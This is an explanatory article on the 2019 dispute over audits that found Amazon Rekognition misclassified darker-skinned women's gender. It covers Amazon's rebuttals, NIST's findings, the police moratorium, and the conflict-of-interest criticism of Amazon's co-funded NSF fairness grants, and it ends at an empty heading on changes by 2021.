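# Criticism of Amazon's funding of AI fairness research during the Rekognition bias dispute

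## What did the audits of Amazon's face-analysis service find?

Amazon sells Rekognition through its cloud-computing division. Customers send it photographs or video, and the software describes what it detects, including faces. In January 2019 two researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, reported that Rekognition had mistaken almost a third of darker-skinned women for men in a test where it made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Amazon rejected the result. Two months later the company announced that it would fund research on fairness in artificial intelligence together with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities. Some researchers welcomed money for an understudied subject. Others saw a conflict of interest, according to Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises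 Eyebrows*.

The main events ran from February 2018 to May 2019:

- February 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, published error rates for the face-analysis software of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.
- 24 January 2019: Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported a second round of tests, which now included Amazon. Within days Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services called the paper misleading, in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019).
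- By 26 March 2019: Amazon and NSF announced their fairness programme, with up to $10 million from each over three years. Long (2019), in *Amazon And NSF Are Committing $10 Million Each For Fairness In AI*, covered it on that date, which is also the day Packt Hub gives for the opening of the call for proposals.
- 3 April 2019: At least 25 AI researchers released an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, as Metz and Singer (2019), in *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*, reported.
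- May 2019: NSF answered a commentary in *Nature* by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, who wanted public money for such research. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) carried the reply.

Journalists immediately connected the grants with the audit. VentureBeat's story on the announcement, *Amazon and National Science Foundation earmark $10 million for AI fairness research*, ended with the error rates and Amazon's denial of them.

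Buolamwini was a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab. She had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which works for more inclusive technology, after face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Raji was finishing an engineering science degree in Toronto and was a mentee at Google AI, according to the University of Toronto's *Study takes aim at biased AI facial-recognition technology* (2019). WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* noted that Google competes with Amazon in cloud computing.

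Much of the later dispute is about the difference between facial recognition and facial analysis. Facial recognition compares faces to find or confirm a person's identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a detective runs a photograph against a database. Facial analysis estimates attributes of a face, such as gender, age or a smile, without identifying the person. Rekognition offers both. Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a House committee, treats recognition as one of several facial analysis tasks and asks lawmakers to regulate them all. Amazon treats recognition and analysis as separate tools. Both audits tested a single analysis task, classifying a face as a woman's or a man's.

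In this field, an audit is a test of a company's system by outsiders. The auditors posed as ordinary customers, sent photographs through the interface that any software developer can use, and compared the systems' answers with labels they already had. They had no access to the companies' code or training data.

### Gender Shades

An auditor needs enough photographs of each group to measure its error rate, and existing collections had too few of some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin. So they built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland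 and Sweden. Those parliaments have many women, and the six populations are towards either the light or the dark end of the range of skin colour.

A dermatologist gave each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step skin classification that doctors use to judge cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people within one category can look very different. Skin colour could also affect error rates for technical reasons, since default camera settings favour lighter skin.

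They then sorted the faces by skin type and gender together. IBM's software misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but the combined sort showed that its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. It misclassified 34.7% of them, compared with 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 7.1% of lighter-skinned women. The gap was wider for Face++, which did best on darker-skinned men, with 0.7% misclassified, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Dark skin alone cannot explain that pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may be associated with facial geometry or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

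IBM's 34.7% error rate on darker-skinned women was the highest any company had for any of the four groups. No company's error rate on lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%. Among darker-skinned women, error rates rose as skin got darker, to as much as 47%. Buolamwini reminded Congress that a random guess between two answers is right half the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, where image quality was consistent and the parliament included people of many skin types. There Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, which largely rules out image quality as the explanation. All the portraits had steady light and faces turned to the camera, so the researchers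 expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

This research had ties to companies before Amazon paid for any of it. The paper lists Timnit Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, so one of the two auditors worked for one of the three companies tested. Microsoft performed best, but the paper reports its 20.8% error rate on darker-skinned women as plainly as the other companies' errors.

### The second audit

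Raji and Buolamwini wanted to learn whether publishing such figures under the companies' names had changed anything. On 21 August 2018 they ran the same benchmark through the current Microsoft, IBM and Face++ software, and through software from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered. They chose Kairos, a small face-recognition firm, because it had responded publicly to the earlier findings, and Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to police forces.

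Raji and Buolamwini calculated each group's error rate by dividing the number of faces given the wrong gender by the number for which the software gave an answer, which excluded any face it failed to detect. They accepted whichever label had the higher score and applied no confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards a result. Applying a threshold can greatly change the measured error. For darker-skinned women, Raji and Buolamwini measured an error of 16.97% in IBM's software, while IBM reported 3.46% when it repeated the test on its own version of the benchmark and counted only answers above a 99% threshold.

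| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no test | 6.6% | no test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no test | 8.7% | no test | 31.4% |

Amazon had the highest overall error rate of the five companies, 8.66%. Its software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, about 7% of lighter-skinned women, about 1% of darker-skinned men and none of the lighter-skinned men. Kairos also made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The three companies from the first audit had all released new versions, which improved most on darker-skinned women, the group on which they had been weakest. Their error rates for that group fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst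 groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

Raji and Buolamwini credit part of this to how the first results were released. The auditors followed the practice of security researchers, who privately warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent the *Gender Shades* paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii with the company names removed, and told them that publication would follow. The names became public in February 2018, through a *New York Times* article and then a conference talk, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the original ones. Raji and Buolamwini say that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each of them, because none wants to be the one that did nothing. IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Megvii (Face++) in 190.

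It is harder to say how much of the improvement the audit caused. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had run the benchmark on their software in 2017 and they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Their 2018 results looked much like those of the other companies a year earlier, and Amazon's overall error was lower than IBM's or Megvii's had been. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii may also have tuned their software to faces like those in the benchmark. The auditors had not given the images to any company, but the published paper contained enough detail for someone to rebuild the set.

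### Eighty-five women

An overall error below 9% does not sound like a scandal, and the group sizes show how it can coexist with a rate of 31%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the 1,270 faces, or about 271 people. Multiplying each group's size by Amazon's error rate gives the number of mistakes:

| Group | Faces | Amazon's error rate | Faces misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 31.4% | 85 |
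| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | about 7% | 21 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | about 1% | 4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,270 | 8.66% | 110 |

Rekognition took 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women for men. Those 85 faces account for 77% of all its errors, from about a fifth of the benchmark. On the other 999 faces it made 25 mistakes, a rate of 2.5%. The overall figure is an average of the four group rates, weighted by the size of each group, and the 703 men in the benchmark contribute almost nothing to it except a larger denominator. (The counts add up to the published 8.66% with all 1,270 faces included, so few or none can have dropped out because the software failed to detect them.)

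The weighting also means the same software can look better or worse depending on whose faces are in the test. With IJB-A's mix of people, 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men, Amazon's four group rates would produce an overall error of about 3%. A company that tested its product on such a collection could report 97% accuracy in good faith, without suspecting that the product misclassified nearly one in three darker-skinned women.

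Chance does not explain the gap. The 31% error rate comes from a group of 271 faces, so its margin of sampling error is five or six percentage points either way. The service made no errors on 385 faces of lighter-skinned men, so the gap between the two groups is several times that margin.

### Outside the test

In August 2018, one version of Rekognition gave the wrong gender for 31% of the darker-skinned women in the benchmark's official portraits. Annotators assigned each person one of two gender labels based on names, titles and appearance, so the benchmark does not measure the error rate for people who are neither men nor women.

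Raji and Buolamwini also did not test whether Rekognition matches faces to identities correctly. Face-matching software can wrongly match two different people or miss that two pictures show the same person. The risk of a false match depends on how many faces are in the database, which may be millions in a police search, and on how similar a pair must be before the system reports it. A gender classifier chooses between only two answers, and its error rate cannot be converted into a rate of false matches, though a system that is poor at classifying gender might well be poor at matching faces too. Raji and Buolamwini warn against assuming that progress on gender classification carries over to other tasks.

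The audit included Amazon because the company sold to law enforcement, but it involved no police photographs, officers or searches for suspects. Buolamwini told Congress in May 2019 that American police departments did not report how their facial recognition systems performed in practice, and that no law set a minimum accuracy for those systems.

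## Were Amazon's objections to the audit sound?

Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), raised five main objections. He wrote that the researchers had tested the wrong feature, had not shared their confidence threshold and had used an outdated version of Rekognition. He also wrote that Amazon could not reproduce their result and that its own tests had found no such gap. Michael Punke, the AWS vice president for global public policy, repeated some of these objections in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, a post mainly about the national law that Amazon wanted. Buolamwini replied on Medium, where the open letter of 3 April also appeared.

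The first three objections are each partly true, but none of the five shows that the published error rates were wrong for the software Amazon was selling in August 2018.

### Facial analysis and facial recognition

Wood complained that the paper described weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products" but tested facial analysis. He wrote that the two use completely different technology and training data, and that customers use analysis mostly to search photo collections.

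The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, took Amazon's side. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) mostly blamed journalists for turning a study of gender classification into a story about policing. It argued that police do not use such software to determine people's gender. ITIF also wrote that the study hardly mentioned facial recognition, which is hard to reconcile with Wood's complaint that the paper was presented as a test of facial recognition.

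Buolamwini answered that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She noted that police can use a gender estimate to narrow a search, and that software may fail to detect darker faces at all, which is a problem for both analysis and recognition. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported that the open letter's signatories disputed Wood's account of the technology. They wrote that analysis and recognition can be directly or indirectly related, depending on how a developer builds the system, and concluded that bias in one is "cause for concern in the other".

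The best evidence on this point came in December 2019 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition software. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs. They agreed with Wood that gender classification is different from face recognition. A gender classifier has its categories built in, whereas a recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. They wrote that two studies widely cited against face recognition had evaluated gender classification instead.

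NIST researchers found demographic gaps in most of the recognition algorithms they tested. The rate of false positives, or wrong matches between different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives, according to NIST's announcement of the study. But some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, and some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces.

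So the signatories were right to be concerned, but their reasoning could not show how any particular product would perform. The NIST study has no data on Rekognition because Amazon did not submit its algorithm, which left outsiders without the most obvious source of evidence about Rekognition's matching errors. Amazon had earlier said that NIST's test could not easily examine a cloud service, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Wood had likewise written that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside AWS, though he offered to help NIST improve its tests.

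### The confidence threshold

Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer. Wood wrote that AWS did not know what confidence threshold the researchers had used, and that results were "much different" at the recommended threshold. ITIF had worked out within three days of the paper's publication that the researchers had not used a threshold.

ITIF's own complaint, that the audit set no threshold, was better. Amazon advised customers in its documentation to use a threshold of 99% or more wherever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture, so the audit might overstate the errors careful customers would see. IBM's much lower error rate in its own retest supports this.

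A confidence threshold lowers the error rate by leaving some faces unclassified. Suppose a system reaches 99% confidence for 95 of 100 lighter-skinned men but only 60 of 100 darker-skinned women, and gets two of those 60 women wrong. Its error rate for the women is only 3.3%, but the other 40 have no usable result. A fair comparison needs both the error rate and the share of faces left unclassified for each group. Wood gave neither for gender classification at 99%. Buolamwini added that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that many users never change the default settings.

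At least one police customer did not follow the advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was one of two police forces known to use Rekognition. Its spokesperson told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The spokesperson later said that the office used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon responded that the county's work was a good example of how the technology helps police, and that the public had not complained in two years of use.

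Grother and colleagues describe a similar search, in which investigators set the threshold to zero and the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every photograph, even if the person pictured is not in the database. The outcome then depends on the reviewer, and studies have found that people vary in how well they do this task and often do it badly.

Wood and Punke both recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police investigations and said Amazon had received no reports of police misuse. The Washington County case makes that assurance much less informative, because Amazon evidently did not count ignoring the threshold as misuse.

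### The old version and the failed reproduction

Amazon did update its facial analysis in November 2018, between the audit's tests and its publication, and Kairos had updated its software in October. Any audit of software that changes every few months will be somewhat out of date by the time it is published, and headlines in the present tense obscured this. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one.

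Amazon could have settled the matter by running the November version on the audit's benchmark and publishing the four error rates, but Wood's post doesn't include them. IBM had published its own retest after the first audit.

Wood wrote that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the study, but did not say which version, photographs or threshold it had tried. If Amazon used the November version or a 99% threshold, his other objections imply that it should have got a different result from the study's. He also wrote that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate.

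Punke made the broader accusation that outside groups, which he did not name, had "refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also tested Rekognition, in 2018, and reported that it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The accusation is partly mistaken if it was aimed at Buolamwini and Raji, who trained no software and so had no training data to release.

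The signatories replied that the Gender Shades project offered its photographs under licence. IBM and Microsoft could not license them, but had obtained comparable results by following the paper's guidelines. Licensing was therefore a real obstacle for companies, but one they could get around. Four scientists affiliated with AWS later tested two classifiers of their own on an in-house copy of the benchmark, and both did significantly worse on darker-skinned women (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*). They did not test Rekognition, but their work shows that Amazon was able to use the benchmark.

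### Amazon's own tests

Wood described two internal tests, one of gender classification and one of face matching.

| | Gender test | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | More than 12,000, of men and women from six ethnicities | Photographs from parliamentary websites, compared with a public set of 1 million images called MegaFace |
| Reported result | No significant difference in accuracy across ethnicities | No false positives at a 99% threshold |
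| Left out of the post | Error rates, threshold, source of the images, skin types | Number of photographs searched, missed matches, results by group |

The six ethnicities were South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. The total is consistent with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each. With 1,000 African American women, an error rate of 31% would have a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points, so the test was large enough to reveal a gap like the one in the audit. Perhaps the November version had improved that much.

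Other explanations fit what Wood published just as well. A threshold could have removed the difficult faces, or the photographs could have been easier. Ethnicity is also a less precise measure than skin type, which the auditors had used. The signatories called Wood's failure to recognise that distinction "disconcerting". Grouping different skin types by ethnicity would narrow a gap, though probably not eliminate one of 30 points. Buolamwini made the more basic objection that outsiders could not assess the result without a demographic breakdown of Amazon's images.

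The matching test measured recognition, so it could not refute a finding about gender classification, and Wood himself had insisted on keeping the two separate. The test is only partly relevant to police use. Any matching system can eliminate false positives if its threshold is high enough, but it will then miss more true matches, and Wood did not report how many Rekognition missed. A result at a 99% threshold also offers little reassurance about a sheriff's office that sets no threshold. The number of searches matters too, because zero errors in 100 independent searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%.

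### The open letter

The letter defending the audit had 26 signatories on the first day, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*. The number later rose to about 45, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. The best known was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had just won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, had been a principal scientist at AWS. Timnit Gebru, who also signed, had helped design the audit's method.

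Much of the letter concerned police work. The signatories warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much, and they criticised Rekognition for sorting everyone into two genders, as VentureBeat reported. They pointed out that no law or required standard ensured that police used the service without infringing civil liberties. Punke had said that Amazon supported legislation, but because none was yet in place, the signatories asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement.

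Some signatories worked for Google and Microsoft, which compete with Amazon in cloud computing. Others were researchers at Facebook, Intel and DeepMind. GeekWire noted that Bengio was an adviser to Microsoft. Microsoft was also backing a bill in Washington state that would make sellers of facial recognition open their systems to outside testing. These ties are a reason to check the letter's claims, most of which can be checked. A published paper gave the guidelines for rebuilding the benchmark, and the sheriff's office had described its practice to a journalist. The Microsoft signatories were also not obviously following company policy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that a ban on all government use "clearly goes too far", although the letter's demand was narrower than that.

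In these press accounts, the dispute was over the audit and police sales. None of them mentions research funding as a subject of the letter, although Amazon and NSF had announced their programme only about a week earlier.

### Skin colour or hair length?

A year later, the AWS-affiliated group around Balakrishnan raised a more serious challenge to the audit's method, about what caused the errors. In photographs of real people, skin colour correlates with other features, any of which might confuse a classifier. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair, for example. If software tends to mistake short-haired people for men, it will make more errors on darker-skinned women even if skin colour itself has no effect.

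To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. Within each set they varied skin colour, hair length and gender and tried to hold everything else constant. Paid annotators then judged what each face looked like, because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended. After the team removed unrealistic or ambiguous images, and those of children and teenagers, 5,335 remained. The two classifiers made more mistakes on the remaining images of women when the women had shorter hair. Changing the skin tone of otherwise similar faces made no consistent difference. The effect of skin colour was again negligible in a regression that also accounted for age, make-up, facial hair and expression.

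Whether hair or skin color causes the errors matters to anyone trying to fix such software. The audit might lead an engineer to add darker-skinned women to the training data, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. The cause matters less to the question of who bears the errors, because knowing that her hair was the reason doesn't help a darker-skinned woman whom the software takes for a man. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves named gender presentation as a possible cause.

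Balakrishnan and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the experiment. They tested two research classifiers and no commercial product, so the results do not explain why Rekognition failed. The generator, trained mostly on white faces, tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would make it look more accurate on dark-skinned women, the group in dispute. The method did not extend easily to matching faces, which *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later studied using its own artificial faces.

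### The halt on police use

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition for one year. Amazon's *We are implementing a one year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* gave only one reason, which was to give Congress time to pass rules. It did not mention the audit or any error rate, so it is not a concession on the technical dispute. In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice, as Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. An update to S.T.O.P.'s *Open Letter to Amazon* objects that "until further notice" falls short of the permanent ban civil rights groups had been campaigning for.

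The halt is narrower than the first announcement suggested. In January 2024, a US Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find images containing nudity, weapons and explosives. Amazon replied that the halt covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, archived copies of the company's terms include that limit only from 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling the service to UK police. Amazon denies the allegation.

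The AWS service terms, as updated in May 2026, still list the halt and exempt searches for missing persons. They also set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which implies that Amazon sees some agencies as outside the halt. Those agencies must train their staff, have a person examine the evidence independently, disclose their use to the public and obtain an independent review before sustained surveillance of anyone, except in emergencies. The conditions do not include a 99% threshold. Congress was still debating the kind of rules Amazon had said it was waiting for. In September 2026, lawmakers revived a bill that would require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026).

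## How much influence did the grant programme give Amazon?

Amazon had no say in which projects won, and the terms in NSF's solicitation (its public call for proposals) gave it no right to hold back a paper. Its influence began after NSF chose the winners, because each team then needed a separate agreement with Amazon for part of its budget. Some critics in 2019 got the terms wrong, but correcting their mistakes does not settle the objection to taking Amazon's money at all.

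### The money

Prem Natarajan, a vice president in Amazon's Alexa AI group, announced the programme and wrote that NSF and Amazon intended to invite more proposals in 2020 and 2021. Their $10 million each therefore had to cover three calls. In the 2019 solicitation, NSF offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, with budgets of $750,000 to $1.25 million each for up to three years. Amazon would provide half of the $7.6 million, according to Government Technology. Three calls of that size would total $22.8 million, slightly more than the $20 million the partners had promised.

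The programme was a small expense for NSF, which had an annual budget of nearly $8.1 billion. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* put the agency's share of the programme at about $3.3 million a year, and its spending on core AI research at very roughly $100 million to $150 million. But this was one of NSF's first calls specifically about fairness in AI, so researchers in that field had few federal alternatives. Amazon also contributed about $3.3 million a year, which made it an equal partner in the programme that best suited those researchers.

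NSF's public award listings do not show how much Amazon paid each project. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the listed budgets include only the agency's portion.

### From application to publication

Under the 2019 solicitation, Amazon's access and powers grew as a project advanced:

| Stage | What Amazon learned | What Amazon could decide or require |
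|---|---|---|
| Application | Nothing | Nothing |
| Merit review | Total numbers of proposals, applicant organisations and ratings | Nothing |
| Award | Winners' names, email addresses, institutions and NSF budget requests | Terms of its own contract or gift |
| Research | What teams told it, which was to exclude non-public information | Reports, calls, meetings and on-site reviews |
| Publication | What everyone else learned | Open-source code, a royalty-free licence and an acknowledgement |

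NSF promised that Amazon would have no role in selecting proposals but made no such promise about the choice of topics. Applicants sent NSF a letter of intent by 10 May 2019 and a full proposal by 25 June. NSF expected each lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, and it returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on testing or using the work in real systems.

Proposals then went through NSF's merit review. Usually, three to ten outside experts review each proposal and advise a programme officer, who recommends to a division director whether to fund it. Reviewers for this programme used NSF's two standard criteria, contribution to knowledge and benefit to society, and three more written for the programme. Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or receive information about individual proposals.

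Earlier corporate partners had much more say than Amazon. In a 2018 programme on edge computing, NSF let the software company VMware comment on the choice of reviewers, observe their panels and read the proposals and reviews. VMware staff also sat on the group that coordinated the award recommendations. In another 2018 programme, on processor design, NSF and Intel each reviewed the proposals and then coordinated the awards.

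After NSF chose the winners of the fairness grants, each project was to receive an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon. Applicants had to budget for the whole project without knowing which funder would pay for what, then revise the budget once NSF and Amazon told them the split. The solicitation set some conditions for both awards, but each funder would otherwise manage its own "at its own discretion". Applicants in 2019 therefore could not learn all the terms of Amazon's agreement from the solicitation.

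During the research, Amazon could require reports in its own format and visit projects to review them. NSF would instruct awardees not to give the company non-public information, and it did not pass on the reports it received. Amazon's researchers could advise a project, or host its students as interns, only if the awardee asked or agreed, and nobody had to follow their advice. Awardees could also refuse any software or computing that Amazon offered. However, each project had to send a senior member to two programme meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle. NSF's spokesman, Robert Margetta, told the Seattle Times that Amazon would host the Seattle meeting.

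Awardees had to publish all results, data and software promptly, though they could delay data and software describing an invention until they had filed for a patent. They had to release their code under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone build it into a closed commercial product. NSF and Amazon ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code on the same terms. Both funders had to agree to any exception. Permissive licences suit companies that sell software, including Amazon's competitors.

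Another condition favoured Amazon in particular. An awardee who patented an invention had to give NSF and Amazon a royalty-free licence to it. If a university patented a method for detecting bias, one of Amazon's competitors might have to pay the university to use its own version of the method, while Amazon would not. Intel had received an almost identical licence in 2018, but VMware had not, because researchers in its programme had to dedicate their intellectual property to the public.

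### The criticisms

Packt Hub collected the first reactions on Twitter. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wrote on 26 March 2019 that Amazon would review applications and "advise" grantees. Amazon did not review applications, although Intel had done so for its own programme a year earlier. Amazon could advise only grantees who agreed to it. The computer scientist Hal Daumé gave a more accurate account the next day, writing that Amazon was not involved in selection "but there are reqs" (requirements).

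Nicholas Weber, an assistant professor at the University of Washington who studied research funding, made the most detailed criticisms. He told the Seattle Times that corporate co-sponsors were "more or less piggybacking" on NSF's peer review. His criticism holds even though Amazon was excluded from that review, because the company could still associate itself with projects that independent experts had chosen in a process NSF ran. But relying on NSF's review also protected researchers, since a company that ran its own competition would have had more power over them.

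Weber's proposed remedy is harder to dismiss. "Just give money to the National Science Foundation," he said in VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*. A donation would have kept the independent review and removed the second agreement, Amazon's reports and its licence. It would also have reduced the contact with industry that NSF wanted. Henry Kautz, whose NSF division oversaw the programme, argued in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* that students would benefit from learning about companies' problems and possible jobs. But NSF could have arranged internships without giving Amazon a contract with every team.

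Weber also warned that researchers who refused company money to avoid a conflict of interest might not apply to a federal programme that otherwise suited them perfectly. The programme's terms support his warning, because NSF and Amazon intended to fund every selected project jointly and the solicitation had no option for an award from NSF alone.

Later evidence does not show how many researchers stayed away. Kautz said in early 2021 that the response to the calls had grown, but the total could rise even if some researchers chose not to apply. Brookings contacted some grantees and found that none had concerns about how NSF selected projects. Those grantees had all been willing to take Amazon's money, so they could not represent the people Weber was worried about. Brookings disclosed that it receives donations from both NSF and Amazon.

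The solicitation also directed researchers to Amazon Research Awards, the company's own grant programme, as a separate source of funding for fairness research. Weber called this "completely bizarre and novel". Margetta agreed it was new, and said NSF wanted to connect researchers with all the funding it could. Nobody had to apply, but NSF was advertising a company's grants in a federal document, and the joint programme's safeguards did not cover those grants.

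Two of Weber's other points were weaker. He thought a company logo at the top of an NSF solicitation was completely new, but NSF (2014) had put one at the top of a call it issued with Intel. The Seattle Times, in its account of his reading, also reported that Amazon would gain insight into the researchers and institutions that applied, but Amazon was to receive only totals for applicants. It would, however, learn who won and could require meetings with them.

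Sarah T. Roberts, an assistant professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that she would love a share of the money but saw "a lot of foxes guarding the hen house". If she meant that Amazon would choose the projects, the solicitation shows that she was wrong. Her remark is more convincing as a criticism of Amazon's conflict of interest. Amazon sold the kind of technology that grantees might find unfair, and it was disputing an audit of one such product when the programme began. Merit review rules could not remove that conflict. VMware and Intel had more control over selection in their own programmes, but those covered computing infrastructure and processors, where research was less likely to embarrass the sponsor.

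### The replies and the welcome

Margetta said that NSF had structured the programme to keep research independent and had checked that it gave Amazon no competitive advantage. He added that NSF's computer science directorate had run corporate partnerships for at least a decade. He said Amazon would have the same rights to patents and other intellectual property as the federal government, and that researchers would know this "from the moment they apply". The solicitation did disclose the licence. But the federal government does not sell cloud software, so equal rights could still give Amazon an edge over its competitors.

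Natarajan's announcement came before most of the criticism and did not discuss conflicts of interest. He wrote that fairness was critical to keeping customers' trust, and that Amazon had to work closely with academics to keep biased data from affecting its systems. That is a plausible business reason to pay for good research, but also a reason to prefer research that improves products over research that damages their reputation.

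Bill Howe, Weber's colleague at the University of Washington's Information School, welcomed the money and Amazon's participation. He called it "really quite huge" because no earlier funding call had focused expressly on fairness in AI. Miriam Vogel, who ran EqualAI, a nonprofit focused on AI bias, also found the partnership encouraging. She wanted researchers and companies to build tools that could find hidden biases in data before AI systems amplified them. The government had proposed cutting more than $1 billion from NSF's 2020 budget, which made new money more attractive.

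### A hypothetical audit of Rekognition

Suppose a university team wants to audit Rekognition with a three-year, $1 million award funded equally by NSF and Amazon. Repeating the 2018 test on the latest version would probably not qualify, because NSF wanted fundamental computer science research. The team could instead propose a new statistical method for detecting bias in systems while they operate, one of the solicitation's suggested topics, and test it on Rekognition.

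Amazon would not see the proposal and could not vote against it. If the team won, Amazon would receive the names of its leaders and could read the abstract that NSF publishes for each award. The researchers would then have to agree on terms for $500,000, half their budget, with the company they meant to audit. The solicitation did not commit NSF to replacing that money if the talks failed or if Amazon ended the agreement early. Amazon might never use this leverage, but a team with salaries to pay would have to consider the risk before applying.

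The team would be fairly well protected from Amazon's influence during the research. It could turn down Amazon's advisers, interns and free computing, and test Rekognition as an ordinary customer. Amazon could ask about progress at meetings and on-site reviews, but NSF's instruction not to share non-public information would give the team good grounds for withholding its error rates until publication.

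That instruction could also hinder good auditing practice. A team that read it strictly could not give Amazon a private warning before publication, like the one the companies in *Gender Shades* received.

Under the solicitation, a team auditing Rekognition would not need Amazon's permission to publish. Its paper would have to acknowledge both funders and state that its conclusions did not necessarily reflect their views. The team would also have to release its data, which would answer Michael Punke's complaint that outside testers had refused to share theirs. But if the audit found that Rekognition had become fair, some readers would doubt the result because Amazon had paid for half of the work.

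A researcher who expected to need Amazon's goodwill later, for a student's internship or an Amazon Research Award, might choose a subject less awkward for the company. This could happen without any threat from Amazon, and merit review could not correct it, because reviewers see only the proposals that researchers decide to write.

### Changes by 2021

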